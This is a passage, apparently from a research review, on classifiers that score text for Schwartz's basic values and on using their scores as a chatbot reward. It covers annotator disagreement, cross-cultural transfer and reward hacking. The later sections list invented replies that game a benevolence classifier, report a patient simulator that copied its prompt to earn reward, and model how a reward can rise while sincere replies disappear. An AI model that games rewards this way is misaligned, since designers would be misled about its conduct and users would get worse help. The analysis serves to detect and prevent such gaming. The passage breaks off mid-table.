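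GPT-4o did at least as well as the average person on 16 of the 19 values. According to the paper's text, the exceptions are stimulation, hedonism and achievement. In its table, however, they are stimulation, personal security and achievement, and GPT-4o did clearly better than people on hedonism.

The other paper, *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025), presents a tool that lets users rank posts by 78 values from six lists, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs, but it doesn't test Schwartz's values. The researchers checked the model's labels for 12 of the 78 values on 30 posts each, with five annotators and a three-point scale (absent, weak or strong). The model's average error was 0.45 and a person's was 0.61.

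These results hold, but a model can match the average rating more easily than a person can. Suppose four people rate the humility of a post 0, 0, 3 and 5. The mean is 2, so a model that answers 2 has no error, while each person's rating differs from the mean of the other three by 2.67 on average. The model has the lower error even though nobody gave a rating of 2, which may not reflect how anyone read the post.

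The same effect appears among real people labeling the Russian texts. Individual annotators chose the reference label 78.1% of the time but agreed with each other only 62.4% of the time. If two people each independently choose the obvious label 78.1% of the time, both choose it 0.781 × 0.781 = 61% of the time, close to the observed 62.4%. A program that always gave the obvious label would therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other, without understanding any text better than they do.

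The scoring can also help the model. Kolluri and colleagues compared the model with the rounded mean of all five ratings, but they compared each person with the mean of the other four, apparently without rounding it. If four people answer 0 and one answers 1, the mean of 0.2 rounds to 0, so a model that answers 0 has no error, while the people's average error is 0.4. Many ratings are 0 in the posts that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used, so a program that always answers 0 would be a useful comparison there too.

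A fairer test asks the model and the person to predict the same thing, such as the ratings of one other reader. Epstein and colleagues ran this test on their posts:

| Source of the prediction | Rank correlation with one person's ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without examples | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| Consensus of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o, trained on 600 posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
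| The trained model, adjusted to the person | 0.334 |

Without training, GPT-4o did worse than another person. After training, it did better than the consensus and about as well as the average of eight or more people. So the claim that Poole and Jahanbakhsh repeat holds for some models and some tests. The choice of measure also matters, because average error favors cautious ratings near the middle, while rank correlation depends on ordering the values correctly. Newer models may score higher, but no single set of labels can match every reader when readers disagree.

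Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also tested their labels against each participant's own judgment instead of a consensus. They took about 270 posts from each participant's feed, ranked them by a value that the participant had rated highly in a questionnaire, and showed the top 20 next to the top 20 of the ordinary feed. The 141 participants picked the re-ranked feed as the one with more of the value in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. They picked it every time for nature and 89.7% of the time for caring, but only 47.1% of the time for interpersonal conformity.

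This is good evidence that readers can see what the labels measure, at least when the program can choose the strongest examples from a large pool. Using the labels as a reward is harder, because it often means comparing several polite answers to the same question, which differ much less than the posts in a feed.

### Text labels and what people say they value

Some uses of a value classifier also assume that its scores correspond to questionnaire answers. BaseAlign's national targets depend on this assumption, as does any system that infers a user's priorities from messages. The obvious test is to collect both text and questionnaire answers from the same people. According to Epstein and colleagues, Boyd and colleagues did something similar in 2015, when they reconstructed people's values from free-text answers and compared them with traditional questionnaires.

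Ponizovskiy and colleagues published the Personal Values Dictionary in 2020. It lists words for each of Schwartz's values, drawn from Facebook updates, blog posts, essays and book chapters. A program can score a person's writing by counting these words, so researchers can compare writing with questionnaire answers on a large scale. They need this comparison to test whether people write most about what they value most.

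Van der Meer and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on ValueNet and the arguments behind the first ValueEval task, then used it to build value profiles of 19,000 Reddit users from 11.4 million comments. Users with less similar profiles tended to disagree more. This suggests the profiles contain real information about people, but topic could also explain the result, since users who write about different topics may get different profiles and disagree for other reasons. Borenstein and colleagues (2024), who also classified Reddit posts, found that expressions of tradition were related to how conservative a US state is. This supports using the labels to describe large groups, but it doesn't show that they can measure one user's priorities.

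One way to correlate text with questionnaires is to check whether a person's ten values come in the same order in both. This correlation can easily overstate a classifier's accuracy, because most people rank benevolence high and power low. For example, the British and French averages that Yao and colleagues used as targets have a rank correlation of 0.92 with each other. A program that ignored the text and gave everyone the same average profile would therefore probably score fairly well.

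It is more demanding to take one value and compare many people, for example to check whether those who rate tradition higher also express it more in writing. Here errors of measurement set a ceiling. Even if the two underlying quantities matched perfectly, the expected correlation would be only

√(reliability of the text score × reliability of the questionnaire score)

If the two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, for instance, the square root of their product is 0.59, so an observed correlation of 0.3 would suggest a true correlation of about 0.5. That might satisfy a psychologist who studies how values relate to language. But a chatbot can use only the observed score, and a correlation of 0.3 means the score accounts for 9% of the variance between people.

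People may also have good reasons not to write about what they value. When Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let people adjust their feeds with a slider for each value, one participant who cared about nature turned the nature slider down because she expected other users to "amplify the worst part" of any post on the subject.

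## Whether the values and classifiers transfer across cultures

Epstein and colleagues' raters were all Americans, so differences between countries can't explain their disagreements. Value classifiers also have to work in other countries, and developers often rely on Schwartz's values being universal. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues, for example, chose his list partly because researchers had tested it across cultures for decades.

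"Universal" could mean that people in many countries organise their values in the same circle. It could also mean that annotators from different cultures label the same text alike, or that a classifier trained on one culture's texts works on another's. The evidence for the first claim is strong, but it doesn't imply the other two, which few studies have tested directly.

### The circle in surveys

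Kiesel and colleagues cite an earlier review in which more than 200 samples from 80 countries support Schwartz's theory. In each sample, researchers check whether people's ratings of neighbouring values correlate more strongly than their ratings of opposite values.

Schwartz's circle of values didn't appear clearly everywhere, and some of the exceptions came from sub-Saharan Africa, India and Malaysia. In *Extending the Cross-Cultural Validity of the Theory of Basic Human Values*, Schwartz, Melech and colleagues (2001) suspected that the questionnaire was the cause, because its abstract items may be hard for people with little Western-style schooling. They tried short portraits of people instead and found roughly the expected structure in South Africa and among Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14.

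Fontaine, Poortinga and colleagues (2008), in *Structural Equivalence of the Values Domain Across Cultures*, compared how values are structured in 38 countries. Chance variation between samples explained much of the deviation from the average circular arrangement of values. But some differences were systematic, and the contrast between growth and self-protection values was sharper in more developed societies.

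A shared circle still doesn't make national averages comparable. For that, the questions must work in the same way in each country, which psychologists call measurement invariance. A simple model of one person's answer to one question is

answer = a + b × strength of the value + error

If the slope b is the same in two countries, the same increase in a value raises the answer by the same amount in both, and researchers can compare how the value relates to other things, such as voting. To compare averages, they also need the intercept a to be the same. Suppose people in two countries care equally about wealth, but in one of them people are embarrassed to admit it, so a is half a point lower there. The national averages will then differ by half a point even though people value wealth equally.

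*Bringing Values Back In* (Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, 2008) tested this on 20 countries in the European Social Survey. It could separate only seven values, because some neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, overlapped too much. For these seven, *b* was similar in all 20 countries, but *a* was similar only within smaller groups of countries. This is a further problem for BaseAlign's national targets, which are averages from the same survey. The British and French targets for power differ by 0.08, or 0.2 points on the original six-point scale, and a small difference in *a* between the two countries could produce that gap.

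### Moving away from ageing parents

These surveys measure how much people care about certain goals, but a value classifier has to identify which acts serve those goals, and the surveys don't cover that.

Suppose a woman moves to a city six hours away for a better job, and her parents are nearly eighty. One reader lives where adult children usually leave and paid carers help the old. Another lives where children are expected to stay nearby, and a third where they are expected to go and send money home. They might label her move like this:

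| Basic value | Children usually leave | Children should stay | Children should send money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Achievement | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Benevolence | 0 | -1 | +1 |
| Conformity | 0 | -1 | +1 |
| Tradition | 0 | -1 | 0 |

All three readers could give the same answers on a values questionnaire. Each might rank benevolence first and see self-direction as the opposite of conformity. They disagree only about how the move affects her parents and what she owes them.

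Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to take a job far from her family. It might tell her to take the job and call home every Sunday. Two readers from different cultures could label this reply differently. A classifier trained on the first reader's labels would probably score it as neutral or slightly positive on benevolence, while one trained on the second reader's labels would score it as negative. The reward for the same reply would therefore depend on who labelled the data.

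### Who labelled the datasets

| Data | Labellers | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| ValueNet | Crowd workers on Mechanical Turk | English descriptions of everyday situations |
| ValueEval 2023 | Western crowd workers | Arguments, about 80% from the United States |
| ValueEval 2024 | More than 70 scholars in nine language teams | News and manifestos in each team's language |
| FULCRA | GPT-4, with three people correcting some labels | Chatbot replies |
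| Epstein and colleagues | American adults | Posts from X |

ValueNet's labels reflect attitudes in English-speaking North America, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. The ValueEval arguments expand an earlier collection, Webis-ArgValues-22, in which 95% of the texts came from the United States, with small parts from Africa, China and India. This widely quoted figure describes the texts rather than the people who labelled them. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues raised the share of texts from outside the United States from 5% to 20%, but they did not similarly widen the range of annotators. They re-hired 13 of the 27 original crowd workers and collected no personal information about them. In their ethics statement, they describe the annotators as Western and warn that these annotators may have misread values in texts from other cultures.

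The 2024 data is much better in this respect. According to Legkas and colleagues, the annotators worked in their mother tongue, so Turkish speakers judged Turkish articles. But each team labelled only texts in its own language, so the data can't show whether Turkish and Dutch readers would label the same sentence alike.

The closest evidence comes from *NLPositionality* (2023), in which Santy, Liang and colleagues asked 1,096 people from 87 countries to judge items from existing datasets, including situations from Social-Chem-101, the corpus behind ValueNet. The corpus's original labels agreed best with the judgments of people from English-speaking countries. These labels record whether an act is socially acceptable rather than Schwartz's values, so the evidence is indirect. But people who disagree about whether an act is acceptable may also disagree about whether it is kind or breaks a norm.

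A direct test would take fairly little work, because the 2024 texts already exist in English translation. The Dutch and Bulgarian teams could each label the same 500 translated sentences, half of them originally Dutch and half Bulgarian. If the Bulgarian team found more benevolence than the Dutch team in both halves, the difference would come from the annotators. If both teams found more in the Bulgarian half, it would come from the texts.

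### Nine teams with the same instructions

The teams' results differ widely. The table combines figures from Kiesel and colleagues with scores by language from Legkas and colleagues. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, measured before the teams discussed their disagreements.

| Language | Agreement | Sentences with any value (%) | Sentences about caring (%) | Labelled sentences for development | F1 on validation data |
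|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.46 | 47 | 4.7 | 4,284 | 0.28 |
| Greek | 0.70 | 62 | 2.4 | 3,658 | 0.26 |
| German | 0.37 | 53 | 1.7 | 3,876 | 0.25 |
| Hebrew | 0.56 | 86 | 1.6 | 4,992 | 0.24 |
| Bulgarian | 0.50 | 64 | 5.9 | 3,624 | 0.23 |
| Italian | 0.61 | 63 | 1.8 | 3,262 | 0.23 |
| English | 0.41 | 31 | 0.6 | 2,590 | 0.22 |
| Dutch | 0.41 | 37 | 0.4 | 3,265 | 0.19 |
| French | 0.69 | 30 | 1.2 | 1,111 | 0.03 |

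The Bulgarian team found caring about 15 times as often as the Dutch team, only partly because it found more values overall. Caring makes up 8% of all the Bulgarian value labels and 1% of the Dutch ones. Other values show similar gaps. Stimulation appears in 7.2% of the Italian sentences and 0.4% of the Dutch, and interpersonal conformity in 4.6% of the Greek and 0.2% of the Italian.

The texts, the annotators and the team leader all change with the language, so we can't conclude from the labels that Bulgarian politicians and journalists talk more about caring. One leader may have told the team to label any mention of pensions as caring, while another may have had it labelled as concern for all people. The organisers' regular meetings with the leaders should have reduced such differences, but Legkas and colleagues still saw different annotation styles in the data.

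### Scores by language

The organisers' 2024 results tables list scores by value but not by language. The last column of the table above comes from a preliminary experiment by Legkas and colleagues with a small multilingual model.

Their paper is inconsistent about how they trained it. The table's caption describes a single model trained on all nine languages, but the text describes separate experiments for each language. The scores fit separate models better. A model trained on all the data would be unlikely to fail only on French, but a model trained only on French could fail because it would have had very few examples. The score for all languages together, 0.30, is also higher than the score for any single language. The paper also reports in one place that models trained on all languages do better, and in another that models trained on one language do.

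If each language had a separate model, the differences in score between languages seem to depend mostly on the amount of data. The rank correlation between a language's score and its number of labelled sentences is 0.83, while the correlation between its score and the annotators' agreement is about zero. These correlations are rough because they cover only nine languages, but they suggest that the low French score is due to a shortage of labelled sentences and is weak evidence about French culture.

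### Translating everything into English

Most teams in the 2024 contest used English translations instead of handling all nine languages. The organisers had made these translations with DeepL and, for Hebrew, Google Translate. Aydin, Shaar and Cardie (2024) took this approach in *Edward Said at Touché*. Their system scored 0.28, and they suggest that translation may have lost cultural nuances.

Translation was probably not their main problem. Legkas and colleagues also submitted systems that used only the translations, and the best of these scored 0.37, compared with 0.39 for their best system for the original texts, which used a larger model. The fairest comparison is between two runs with the same base model, which scored 0.36 on the original texts and 0.35 on the translations, although only the translated run included markers for the values in the preceding sentences. In another pair,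 the translated run scored higher, at 0.37 against 0.34, perhaps because its base model specialised in English.

The language of the text seems to matter little to the overall score. Comparing the original texts with their translations isolates language fairly well, because the topics, genres and labels stay the same. For the same reason, it leaves most of the cultural question unanswered. A translated Hebrew sentence keeps the Hebrew team's labels, and an article about the Knesset is still recognisably Israeli. A classifier trained on these translations therefore learns nine sets of judgements in one language. If it is used to score an English chatbot, its scores for caring will reflect a blend of all nine.

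### An Islamic text, a Chinese website and an American newspaper

For the 2023 contest, the organisers collected three small sets of arguments from other sources. One comes from the *Nahj al-Balagha*, a collection of sermons, letters and sayings attributed to the early Islamic leader Ali ibn Abi Talib. The others come from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and from *New York Times* editorials about the pandemic. Researchers extracted or rephrased the arguments and translated the Chinese and Islamic ones, so the classifiers received only English text.

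The table shows how three systems performed on these sets and the main test set. BERT and Llama-2-7B were trained only on the main training arguments.

| Test set | Arguments | Average share per category (%) | BERT | Llama-2-7B, trained | Adam-Smith ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1,576 | 15 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Zhihu | 100 | 13 | 0.39 | 0.43 | – |
| *Nahj al-Balagha* | 279 | 7 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
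| *New York Times* | 80 | 8 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

The ensemble's Zhihu score is missing because Zhihu was part of the validation data. The ensemble scored 0.71 on the rest of that data, far above its test score, so it was probably trained on some of it. Kiesel and colleagues also report a higher Adam-Smith score of 0.40 on the *Nahj al-Balagha*. This score is probably from another version of the system, which combined the classifiers differently and did better on the *Nahj al-Balagha* but worse on the main test set.

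Cultural distance doesn't seem to explain the drops. Most of the training arguments are American, but the *New York Times* arguments were the hardest of the three sets for every system. The Chinese arguments were the easiest, and BERT scored almost as well on them as on the main validation set (0.39 against 0.41).

Some of the drop comes from lower precision on rare categories. On the main test set, where the average category applies to 15% of arguments, the ensemble has a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.62, so it wrongly flags about 10.5% of the arguments that don't belong to a category. If recall and this error rate stay the same while the share falls to 7%, as in the *Nahj al-Balagha*, F1 drops from 0.56 to about 0.41. The actual score is 0.34, so rarity accounts for roughly 15 of the 22 lost points. For the *New York Times*, it accounts for only about 12 of 31. These estimates are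 approximate because they treat averages over the categories as if they described a single category. They leave about 7 points unexplained for the Islamic text and 19 for the American newspaper, and genre is a more likely cause of that difference than culture.

The *New York Times* set is also too small to rank systems. Hitachi's system did best, scoring 0.34 against 0.27 for Adam-Smith's best run. It had a perfect score on interpersonal conformity, where Adam-Smith's scored zero, but only one of the 80 arguments belongs to that category. Because the 17 categories count equally, that one argument accounts for about six points of the seven-point lead. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the lead to the value definitions that Hitachi's system used.

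Achievement and tradition are each about as common in the *Nahj al-Balagha* as in the main test set, so rarity can't explain any difference between a category's scores on the two sets. Achievement occurs in about 26% of the arguments in both. The seven best teams on the *Nahj al-Balagha* all scored about as well on achievement there as on the main set, or better. Tradition occurs in about 10% of the arguments in both, but all seven teams scored lower on it in the *Nahj al-Balagha*, six of them by 12 to 22 points.

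The detailed labels suggest why. In the *Nahj al-Balagha*, every argument labelled as tradition concerns religious faith and none concerns respect for customs, but in the largest source of training arguments, customs are more common than faith. The classifiers apparently learned a version of tradition that fitted the Islamic text less well. The *Nahj al-Balagha* set has only 28 arguments about tradition, though, so a few unusual ones could also be responsible, and they would affect all seven teams.

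The same Western crowd workers labelled all three test sets, and an expert among the organisers reviewed the labels for the Islamic text. A high score on the Islamic text therefore means that a classifier can predict how Western annotators would read a translated Islamic saying. Muslim readers might label it differently, and the test wouldn't detect this.

Adam-Smith's fall to 0.20 on the 2024 data has even more possible causes. The genre, the countries, the annotators and the frequency of the values all changed at once, so none of the fall can be attributed to culture alone.

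### One vocabulary with local weights

Many designers would like to keep one classifier for the whole world and adjust only the importance of each value. The reward for a reply would be

R = Σ w × s

where s is the classifier's score for a value, w is the weight that a community gives to that value, and the sum runs over the values. The scores stay the same everywhere, and only the weights are local.

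There is a good case for using the same classifiers across cultures and changing only the weight given to each value. Schwartz's circular arrangement of values holds in most of the countries where researchers have looked for it, so the same list of values makes sense to people almost everywhere. Questionnaires can measure each community's weights cheaply, while labelling texts separately for each community is slow and expensive. The ValuesML project, for example, needed 70 scholars to label its texts.

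Disagreements about acts may also come from different assumptions about the facts. The three readers of the woman's move filled in different facts about her parents. If the text said that her father couldn't wash or eat without her and that nobody else would come to help, all three would probably label the move as opposed to benevolence. If it said that her parents had urged her to go and that her brother lived next door, all three might drop the objection. On this view, people everywhere would label a fully described act the same way, and a classifier needs more context rather than a different set of labels for each country.

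But users seldom describe their situation fully, and annotators fill the gaps with what is normal where they live. Weights can't correct this afterwards. If the classifier has learned from readers who expect children to leave, its benevolence score for the move is 0, which stays 0 under any weight. A designer could imitate the second reader's disapproval with a negative weight on self-direction, but the bot would also lose reward for encouraging someone to choose her own hobbies.

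Even with more context, readers from different cultures would still label some values differently, because Schwartz's definitions of those values refer to local standards. Achievement and conformity depend on the standards of one's society, and tradition depends on the customs of one's culture or religion. Two readers can apply the definition of conformity correctly and still label the same act differently, because it breaks a norm in only one of their countries. Benevolence depends on who counts as close, which may include second cousins in some places but not in others. Hedonism and concern for nature seem to depend less on local rules, so a shared classifier is more plausible for them.

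A designer could instead make the scores local too, by specifying whose reading the classifier should predict. Legkas and colleagues' system does something like this with a separate output section for each language. But language is only a rough stand-in for culture. A French section trained only on the French team's labels would give the same scores for a reader in Dakar as for one in Lyon. Each additional community also needs its own labelled examples, and the French score of 0.03 suggests that about a thousand labelled sentences from one community are far too few to train a small model.

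## What gaming a value classifier looks like

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a chatbot heavily to score well on a classifier of Schwartz's values and then checks the values in its replies independently. Qiu and colleagues trained on such a reward, but they measured how well the bot predicted human replies. Yao and colleagues had people judge harm, but measured values with the same classifier that had supplied the reward. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had a separate language model rate the values in their adapters' replies. However, the adapters learned from a fixed set of paired replies, so training could not search for replies that a classifier overrates.

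Most claims about how a bot would game a value classifier are therefore predictions. Even an observed symptom may have several explanations, as Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety. If a bot's benevolence score rose but readers found it no more benevolent, the bot might be repeating the word "kind" or writing longer replies, or the readers might have missed a real improvement. Only a test that removed the suspected cause could tell these explanations apart.

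### Five replies to one question

Suppose a designer rewards an agent for benevolence, and a user writes that her flatmate has lost his job and is late with the rent, and asks what to do. A sincere reply might be "Ask him what he can manage this month, then go to the landlord together and offer the rest in March." A classifier could easily miss the benevolence in this reply because it contains no obvious benevolence words. The replies in the table are invented, and each could score higher while helping less.

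| Exploit | Reply | Observed or predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the value | "This calls for benevolence. Be kind, helpful and forgiving." | Observed in prompted models, predicted under training |
| Adding a moral sentence | "Check whose names are on the lease. And remember, we should all look after one another." | Predicted |
| Touching many values | "Protect your home, respect his freedom, honour your agreement, aim high and care for everyone." | Predicted under training, observed in a milder form without it |
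| Repeating the persona | "I volunteer at a food bank. I love to volunteer at the food bank." | Observed with a different kind of reward |
| Contradicting the stated value | "I care deeply about your flatmate, so change the locks while he's at his interview." | Predicted |

An agent can raise its reward by naming the value if the classifier relies on keywords, as one trained on ValueNet may. A prompt that names the value already raises the score from such a classifier, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh print some replies that name values even though the prompt forbids it.

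Some evidence also suggests that a model expresses a value differently on request. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) collected replies to questions from real conversations, with and without a system prompt that assigned the model a value. For each condition, they had GPT-4o-mini sort the replies by whether they expressed the value, then computed the average difference in the model's internal state between the two groups. The results for the two conditions overlapped, but the part specific to prompting made models follow instructions more closely in general, even in translation. Expressing a value on request is therefore partly just following instructions, and the label "expressed" doesn't show how much.

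The sentence about looking after one another can raise the reply's score without changing the advice, because the classifier scores the reply as a whole. A designer could instead score each sentence separately and average the results, so that a reply with one sentence at 0.9 and four neutral ones would score only 0.18. But this would also penalise a sincere reply for including practical details, such as the landlord's phone number.

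When the reward adds up scores over the values, a reply can raise it by mentioning many of them. BaseAlign's main target is 1 for five values, and if the distance is a sum of absolute differences, each of the five that the reply mentions favourably can add a point to the reward, whether or not that value is relevant. Dividing the value vector by its length would help if the target were a single value, because five equal scores would shrink to 0.45 each. It wouldn't help if the target were five equal values, because the list of platitudes would match it perfectly.

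A reward for resembling a persona is highest when the agent copies the persona's sentences, and the repetition discount in Qiu and colleagues' Algorithm 1 is weakest for such close matches.

To penalise the reply about the locks, a classifier would have to infer that the flatmate will be locked out. ValueNet's one-sentence situations provide little training in such inferences. If the reward treated opposition to a value as mere absence, as Abbo and Belpaeme do in their count, cruel advice would not reduce the reward a bot received for adding a kind phrase. A classifier with polarity could give the reply a negative score, but only if the advice affected its output more than the opening words did.

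Most of these exploits are what *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls feature-level exploitation, in which a model amplifies surface traits that go with high scores. The survey describes this as the most common form of reward hacking and lists flattery and needless length among its examples. According to the survey, a reward reduces a complicated goal to a number, so very different replies can get the same score. Training then moves towards whichever is easiest to produce.

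### A rising reward and no sincere replies

A toy example shows how this could happen with a classifier that looks respectable in tests. Suppose a bot gives only two kinds of reply, sincere ones and ones that merely name benevolence, and earns 1 whenever the classifier detects the value. The classifier detects 60% of the sincere replies and 95% of the others. For an even mix, the average reward is

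0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.775

| Replies that only name the value | Sincere replies | Average reward | Share of detections that are sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.775 | 39% |
| 75% | 25% | 0.863 | 17% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.915 | 7% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.950 | 0% |

Sincere expression would fall from half of the replies to none while the reward rose smoothly from 0.775 to 0.95. A designer looking only at the reward curve could not tell this bot from one that had become kinder.

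The example assumes that the bot can change only the proportions of the two kinds of reply. A real bot might also learn which sincere replies the classifier detects. These earn 1 each, so naming the value would earn no more. Training could then produce a bot that is sincere but always uses the same few phrases. Whether the bot learns to do this or to name the value probably depends on which is easier to learn, and stock phrases are easy to learn.

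Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a substitute reward unhackable if raising its average can never lower the average of the true reward. If every possible mix of behaviour is allowed, hardly any useful reward meets this condition, because either the substitute must rank all behaviour exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards must be constant.

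The toy example shows why the condition is so strict. Suppose a better classifier detects the value in 60% of sincere replies, 30% of replies that only name the value, and 5% of plain ones. A bot whose replies are 10% sincere and 90% plain gets an average reward of 0.105. If it switches to naming the value every time, it gets 0.30, even though none of its replies are sincere now. The classifier is therefore hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, which only requires that some harmful change can raise the reward. But sincere replies would get 0.60, so a bot that trained for long enough would probably end up sincere.

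Some researchers have trained against a classifier without noticing any gaming. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025), which does not use Schwartz's values, takes its reward from a frozen classifier with four scores. Its training method, GRPO, compares several replies to the same prompt. The paper suggests that this comparison and the multiple scores "seemed to prevent extreme deviations". Comparison alone is unlikely to be the reason. In the toy example, a reply that names the value scores higher than a sincere one, so it would also win a comparison within a group. Training also lasted only a few thousand updates, which may have been too few for the bot to find the classifier's weak spots.

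### AI debaters invoke more values per turn

The closest evidence on touching many values comes from models trained without a value reward. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (Li, Li et al., 2026) compares human and AI-written debates on 60 topics from a collection of Chinese debating competitions. For each topic, five systems each wrote a debate with the same sides, number of turns and approximate length as one human debate. Four were general models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and the fifth was R-Debater, a system built for debating. The general models were instructed to write one turn at a time and not to mention value categories.

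A language model then extracted the reasons given in each turn, and another scored every reason on the ten basic values. Li and colleagues rescaled these scores to sum to 1 and averaged them over each turn and each debate. They counted a value as present in a debate if its share was at least 5%.

They also measured how widely the values are spread, using entropy:

H = −Σ p × log p

where p is the share of each value. Entropy is 0 if a turn is about a single value and highest if all ten have equal shares. With natural logarithms, e to the power H gives the number of equally common values that would produce the same entropy, which is easier to interpret.

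| Measure | Human debates | AI-written debates |
|---|---|---|
| Values present per debate | 4.88 | 5.40 to 5.60 |
| Entropy per turn | 1.252 | 1.470 to 1.553 |
| Equivalent number of equal values per turn | 3.5 | 4.3 to 4.7 |
| Entropy per debate | 1.651 | 1.712 to 1.761 |

The AI-written debates invoked more values than the human ones, but the difference is mainly within single turns, where the AI systems divided their appeals among more values. Over whole debates the gap is much smaller, and for GPT-5.4 it isn't statistically significant. Human debaters apparently invoke nearly as many values overall, but fewer at a time. On the motion that love is a necessity for humanity, for example, the quoted human turns repeatedly appeal to human worth and care, while R-Debater's add pleasure, social stability, achievement and free choice.

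The difference per turn remained after Li and colleagues controlled for length, vocabulary, repetition and the number of reasons. When they checked their program against people, about a quarter of the value labels it had assigned were wrong, so part of the difference could still come from false positives if these are more common in machine-written text. But 120 judges from university debate teams, who didn't know which debates were human, picked the human debate as the more focused in 74% of the comparisons that included one.

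The same judges rated GPT-5.4 slightly higher than people for how clearly the values came across (6.01 against 5.77 out of 7), but lower for focus (5.47 against 5.91).

The study suggests that language models already tend to touch on many values at once, though it isn't an example of gaming, because none of these systems had trained on a value reward. A reward that adds up value scores would strengthen this tendency, and a penalty for drifting from the original model would do little to prevent that, because the bot would need to drift only slightly.

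### A patient simulator that copied its prompt

*Multi-Objective Aligned Small Language Model Framework for SUD Patient Dialogue Generation* (Naduvilakandy, Jang and Al Hasan, 2026) describes a dialogue model that repeated its instructions to earn a reward. The model plays patients with drug problems so that trainee counsellors can practise. Its prompt contains a task description, the patient's history, a counsellor's question and a "cognitive component" that the reply should convey, such as a belief or a way of coping.

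The model often failed to use the important parts of this long prompt, so Naduvilakandy and colleagues rewarded it for attention, which measures how strongly each word it writes draws on each part of the prompt. They also rewarded longer replies, up to 130 words. To see what each reward did, they trained versions with only one of the rewards. The overlap figures in the table are ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words a reply shares with a part of the prompt.

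| Reward | Overlap with cognitive component | Overlap with question | Replies under 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the component | 0.532 | 0.028 | 98.4% |
| Attention to the question | 0.023 | 0.647 | 94.7% |
| Length | 0.047 | 0.081 | 0.0% |
| All three | 0.056 | 0.093 | 0.0% |

When they read the replies, they found that many from models trained on a single attention reward copied the relevant part of the prompt almost word for word, which they call reward hacking. Copying a belief is a much easier way to attend to it than expressing it in the patient's own words, which is what the designers had expected the model to do. A reward for resembling a persona can be gamed in the same way, though it measures the text rather than the model's internal state.

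Combining the rewards stopped the copying, which Naduvilakandy and colleagues present as a better balance between them. However, the combined version's overlap scores are close to those of the version trained on length alone. The length reward may therefore be the main reason the copying stopped, because a short copied phrase no longer earned a high reward. It would not stop a model from copying the phrase and then padding the reply to 130 words.

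### Side effects on other values

Rewarding one value may also change a model's support for others. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) introduces a way to measure these changes, using a dataset of 29,568 combinations of a scene, a value and an action that supports or violates the value. The model rates the actions on a five-point scale before and after an intervention, and the difference in ratings shows how its support for each of Schwartz's ten values has shifted.

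Their simplest measure divides the average shift in another value by the shift in the target. If a prompt raises security by 0.20 and conformity by 0.10, conformity has moved by half a point for every point of intended change. The measure they call the tax concerns whether values shift together from scene to scene. They correlate the shifts of every pair of values and combine the correlations into one number for the whole system:

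nVAT = ‖R‖ / √10

Here R is the table of correlations between the ten values, and ‖R‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

Chen and Shen steered four models with two, four or eight examples in the prompt, to strengthen security or suppress power, hedonism or stimulation. The tax was between 0.09 and 0.15. They conclude that interventions with similar gains can have very different taxes, but their prompting results support this only weakly. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the gain ranges from 0.20 to 0.83, while the tax stays between 0.11 and 0.13 for every target.

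The printed formula also can't be quite the one used in the calculation, because each value has a correlation of 1 with itself and the result could never be below 1. If the calculation left out these ten self-correlations, a tax of 0.09 to 0.15 corresponds to a typical correlation of only 0.03 to 0.05 between the shifts of two different values. In that case, the side effects this measure captures are small, at least for steering by prompt.

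The tax can also miss the side effects that matter most to a designer. If support for power fell by exactly 0.3 in every scene, its shift would not vary and so could not correlate with anything, although the average shift would reveal the change. Chen and Shen also count any joint movement as a drawback, even if it is desirable. But according to Schwartz's theory, a bot that becomes more benevolent should often become more universalistic too. An equal rise in power and achievement, which are on the opposite side of the circle, would be more suspicious.

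### Stated values and chosen actions

A model's stated values may also differ from the values its choices serve, which researchers call the value–action gap. Chen and Shen's ratings are closer to conduct than questionnaire answers are, because they concern specific acts, but a model can approve of an act without choosing it. For example, a bot could rate "help the flatmate talk to the landlord" highly and then recommend changing the locks.

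A designer could test for the gap between a bot's stated values and its actions with scenes like Chen and Shen's, which come with actions for and against the same value. The designer would first ask the bot how important benevolence is in the scene, then have it choose between two actions in a separate conversation. Both actions would be described in equally plain language, so that the bot couldn't identify the right one by its warm wording. If the bot can use tools, the test could also check which email it sends to the landlord.

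Gaming would probably widen the gap between how often a bot stresses a value and how often it acts on it. The designer would have to measure this gap before and after training, because models may already have one before any value training. Suppose the bot stresses benevolence in 60% of scenes and chooses the benevolent action in 55%. If training raises the first figure to 95% and leaves the second at 55%, the reward has changed what the bot writes about benevolence but not what it chooses.

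### How much a drift penalty helps

The usual defence against gaming is the penalty for drifting away from the original model. For the toy example, its effect can be calculated. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty, which gives each reply a probability proportional to

(its original probability) × exp(R / β)

where R is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

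Suppose the original bot gives 10% sincere replies, 1% replies that only name benevolence, and 89% plain ones. The classifier flags 60%, 95% and 5% of them. If each kind of reply earns its average reward, the formula gives these results:

| Penalty β | Sincere | Only name the value | Plain | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 89% | 0.11 |
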